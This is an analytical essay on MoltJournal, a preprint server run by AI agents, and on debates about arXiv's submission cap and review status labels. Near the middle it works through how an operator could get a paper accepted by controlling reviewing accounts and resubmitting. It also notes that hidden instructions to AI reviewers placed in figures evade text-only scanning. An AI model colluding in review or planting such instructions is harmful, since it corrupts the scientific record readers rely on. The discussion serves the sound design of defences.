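MoltJournal is a preprint server where AI agents submit, review and revise papers, with no human author to hold responsible. Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam launched it in November 2026. It has no editor-in-chief, and software enforces its five rules, so an agent can't get an exception by persuading someone.

Torres describes three main features. Agents earn publishing credits only by writing reviews that an editor judges adequate. The software chooses reviewers from different model families where it can. It also records every submission, review and decision in an event log that anyone can download.

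Using reviewers from different model families helps a little. Given the error correlations in *SynthAVE*, three reviewers from one family are equivalent to about 1.5 independent reviewers, and three from different families to about 1.8.

MoltJournal's log is its bigger improvement over other archives. arXiv doesn't publish the papers it turns down, so an outsider can't tell whether a submitter's one accepted paper came after nine rejections. MoltJournal's log lets a reader count an agent's failed submissions, see whether two accounts keep approving each other's papers, and work out which reviewers' objections led to corrections. The log would still omit experiments that an agent ran on its own computer and never submitted.

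### How many reviews each author owes

If every paper needs three reviews, the authors together must write three reviews for each paper they submit. An agent that works alone and submits one paper a month must therefore write three reviews a month. The table shows how this number changes in a few simple cases.

| Case | Reviews each author must write per paper |
|---|---|
| One author, one round of review | 3 |
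| Four authors who share the work | 0.75 |
| One author; the editor rejects a quarter of reviews as inadequate | 4 |
| One author; every paper is revised and reviewed again | 6 |

Rejected papers also need reviews, so if the journal accepts one submission in three and each gets three reviews, it uses nine reviews for each paper it publishes. Authors must therefore spend their credits when they submit. If they spent three credits only on acceptance, the journal would be short of six reviews for every paper it published.

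A new journal also faces a deadlock, because agents need credits to submit papers but can't earn any until there is a paper to review. The operator has to give the first agents some credits. If it gives them to every new account, anyone can avoid reviewing by opening more accounts.

Owing three reviews per paper would limit how much people submit, because at two hours each, the reviews would add six hours of work to every paper. A system as fast as FARS would owe about 860 reviews a month, but at roughly four cents per review, as at the Journal of Agent Research, it could write them all for around $34. The credits ensure that reviews get written, but they don't slow the supply of papers from agents or ensure that the reviews are good.

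### What stops cheap reviews

The editor's judgement is the only check that keeps a careless review from earning a credit. Suppose a quick review of the text costs four cents and a careful one that runs the code costs $2, and the editor approves 60% of the quick reviews and 95% of the careful ones. A quick reviewer then pays about seven cents per credit, and a careful reviewer pays $2.11. The editor would have to reject 98% of the quick reviews to make the cost per credit equal.

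A penalty would work better than stricter approval. If an agent lost three credits for each inadequate review, a quick reviewer would lose 0.6 credits per review on average (0.6 − 0.4 × 3), while a careful one would gain 0.8. Any agent whose reviews passed less than three quarters of the time would lose credits by reviewing.

But a penalty is no use unless the editor can recognise a good review. A quick review may be specific, polite and well organised even when its main objection is wrong. The text-only referees on Agent AlphaXiv objected almost as often to corrected drafts as to flawed ones, yet an editor who read only their reports would probably have found the reports adequate. The editor also has to judge three reviews for every paper, so the shortage of attention moves from the reviewers to the editor.

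MoltJournal could test reviewers by slipping papers into their queue, some with a planted fault and others with the same fault corrected. Using both versions would catch reviewers who approve everything as well as those who object to everything. The tests would have to look like ordinary submissions and change often, because the public log would eventually reveal them.

Operators can also use reviews to help their own papers. Suppose an operator controls 20% of the reviewing accounts, spread over several model families, and the software picks three reviewers at random and accepts a paper if most of them approve it. The operator will control at least two of the three about 10% of the time. Even if honest reviewers always reject the paper, seven attempts would give it a better than even chance of acceptance. The 21 quick reviews would cost less than a dollar. A reader of the event log could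 see any earlier rejections if the operator resubmitted from the same account with a recognisable paper.

Hidden instructions to AI reviewers are another risk. Torres notes that the ones the researcher Nick Brown found in published papers were inside figures. A defence that scans only a paper's text, as aiXiv's does at first, might miss these.

### Whether archives should slow science down

The scientist Avasthi (2026) objects to the reasoning behind arXiv's cap more than to the limit of two itself. AI removed a practical limit on how fast people could write papers, and in Avasthi's view arXiv has reimposed one by policy, based on how much time its volunteers have. The amount of science that enters the record then depends on moderators instead of on how much science people do. Someone who runs agents overnight can now get from a question to a result in days, and Avasthi considers this human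 science because people still choose the questions and judge the results.

Avasthi's argument is strongest for a small team with good automation, which could have five sound results in a month and have to hold back three, while a large laboratory can divide its submissions among its members. The argument is weaker for the archive as a whole, because the cap applies to each submitter and total submissions still rose. Researchers can also post papers elsewhere, though fewer people may read them there.

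In an earlier post, Avasthi warned that supporters of open science were building journals by accident, adding filters whenever AI made them nervous. The rule on review articles fits that description because it requires approval from a journal or conference, but the cap doesn't, because a moderator can refuse a third paper without judging it.

*Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* (Cutts, 2026) takes the other side. Cutts begins with Slowly, an app that delivers digital letters later the further away the recipient lives, and asks whether science would be better off with "excel or exit" than with "publish or perish". The comparison works best as a case for giving authors time to doubt their own results. Epoch's agents and those in Kirgis's study settled on weak results quickly, and a person who had to wait two weeks for the next submission might use the time to run another test.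 But a delay doesn't make anyone do that, because an agent can finish a paper in two and a half hours and hold it until the next submission is allowed.

Avasthi and Cutts are partly arguing about different things, since Avasthi wants results to reach other researchers quickly and Cutts wants fewer and better papers. An archive could accept results quickly and still be selective about which ones it highlights. One way is to have a model choose. In a protein design competition run by Anthropic and Adaptyv, an AI was given a prompt to choose which entries would be tested in a laboratory. Torres describes an account by one competitor, Yue Shen, who pointed out that the organisers published the prompt but no documentation of the software that ran it. Entrants could therefore see the criteria but not check how the organisers had applied them. Publishing the criteria also lets entrants write for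 the model, which is a problem if the model rewards style.

*What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?* (Hahnel, 2026) argues that more publishing isn't bad in itself and that what matters is who checks the work. Hahnel writes that the research repository Figshare is under the same pressure as arXiv, but that an overloaded system doesn't mean people should share less. Someone who develops a theory over a weekend with a frontier model may be wrong or may have rediscovered something old, but both have always happened to researchers without AI.

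Hahnel wants every contribution to carry a visible status label wherever it goes. The label might show that nobody has reviewed a paper, that someone has rerun its code, or that a replication has failed. Nanopublications lack such a label, so a reader can miss a later dispute.

There is good evidence that readers need such labels, because they can't count on finding the later work themselves. René Bekkers of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam tested fifteen AI literature search tools on 48 known replications of research on charitable giving. The best tool found about a third of them, and most found fewer than ten. All fifteen together found only half, according to Torres, and longer prompts with explanations and examples didn't help. A search that finds no replications is therefore only weak evidence that none exist.

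A status label such as "reviewed" could mean anything from a laboratory replication to a reading of the text that cost four cents, so the label would have to specify the check, who did it and when. Somebody also has to do the checking, which is why Hahnel wants academia to reward replication, correction and synthesis, and to let AI help authors check their papers before they ask anyone else to. Under arXiv's cap, a replication counts the same as a new result, so a researcher who writes up a repeat of someone else's experiment uses half of that month's allowance.
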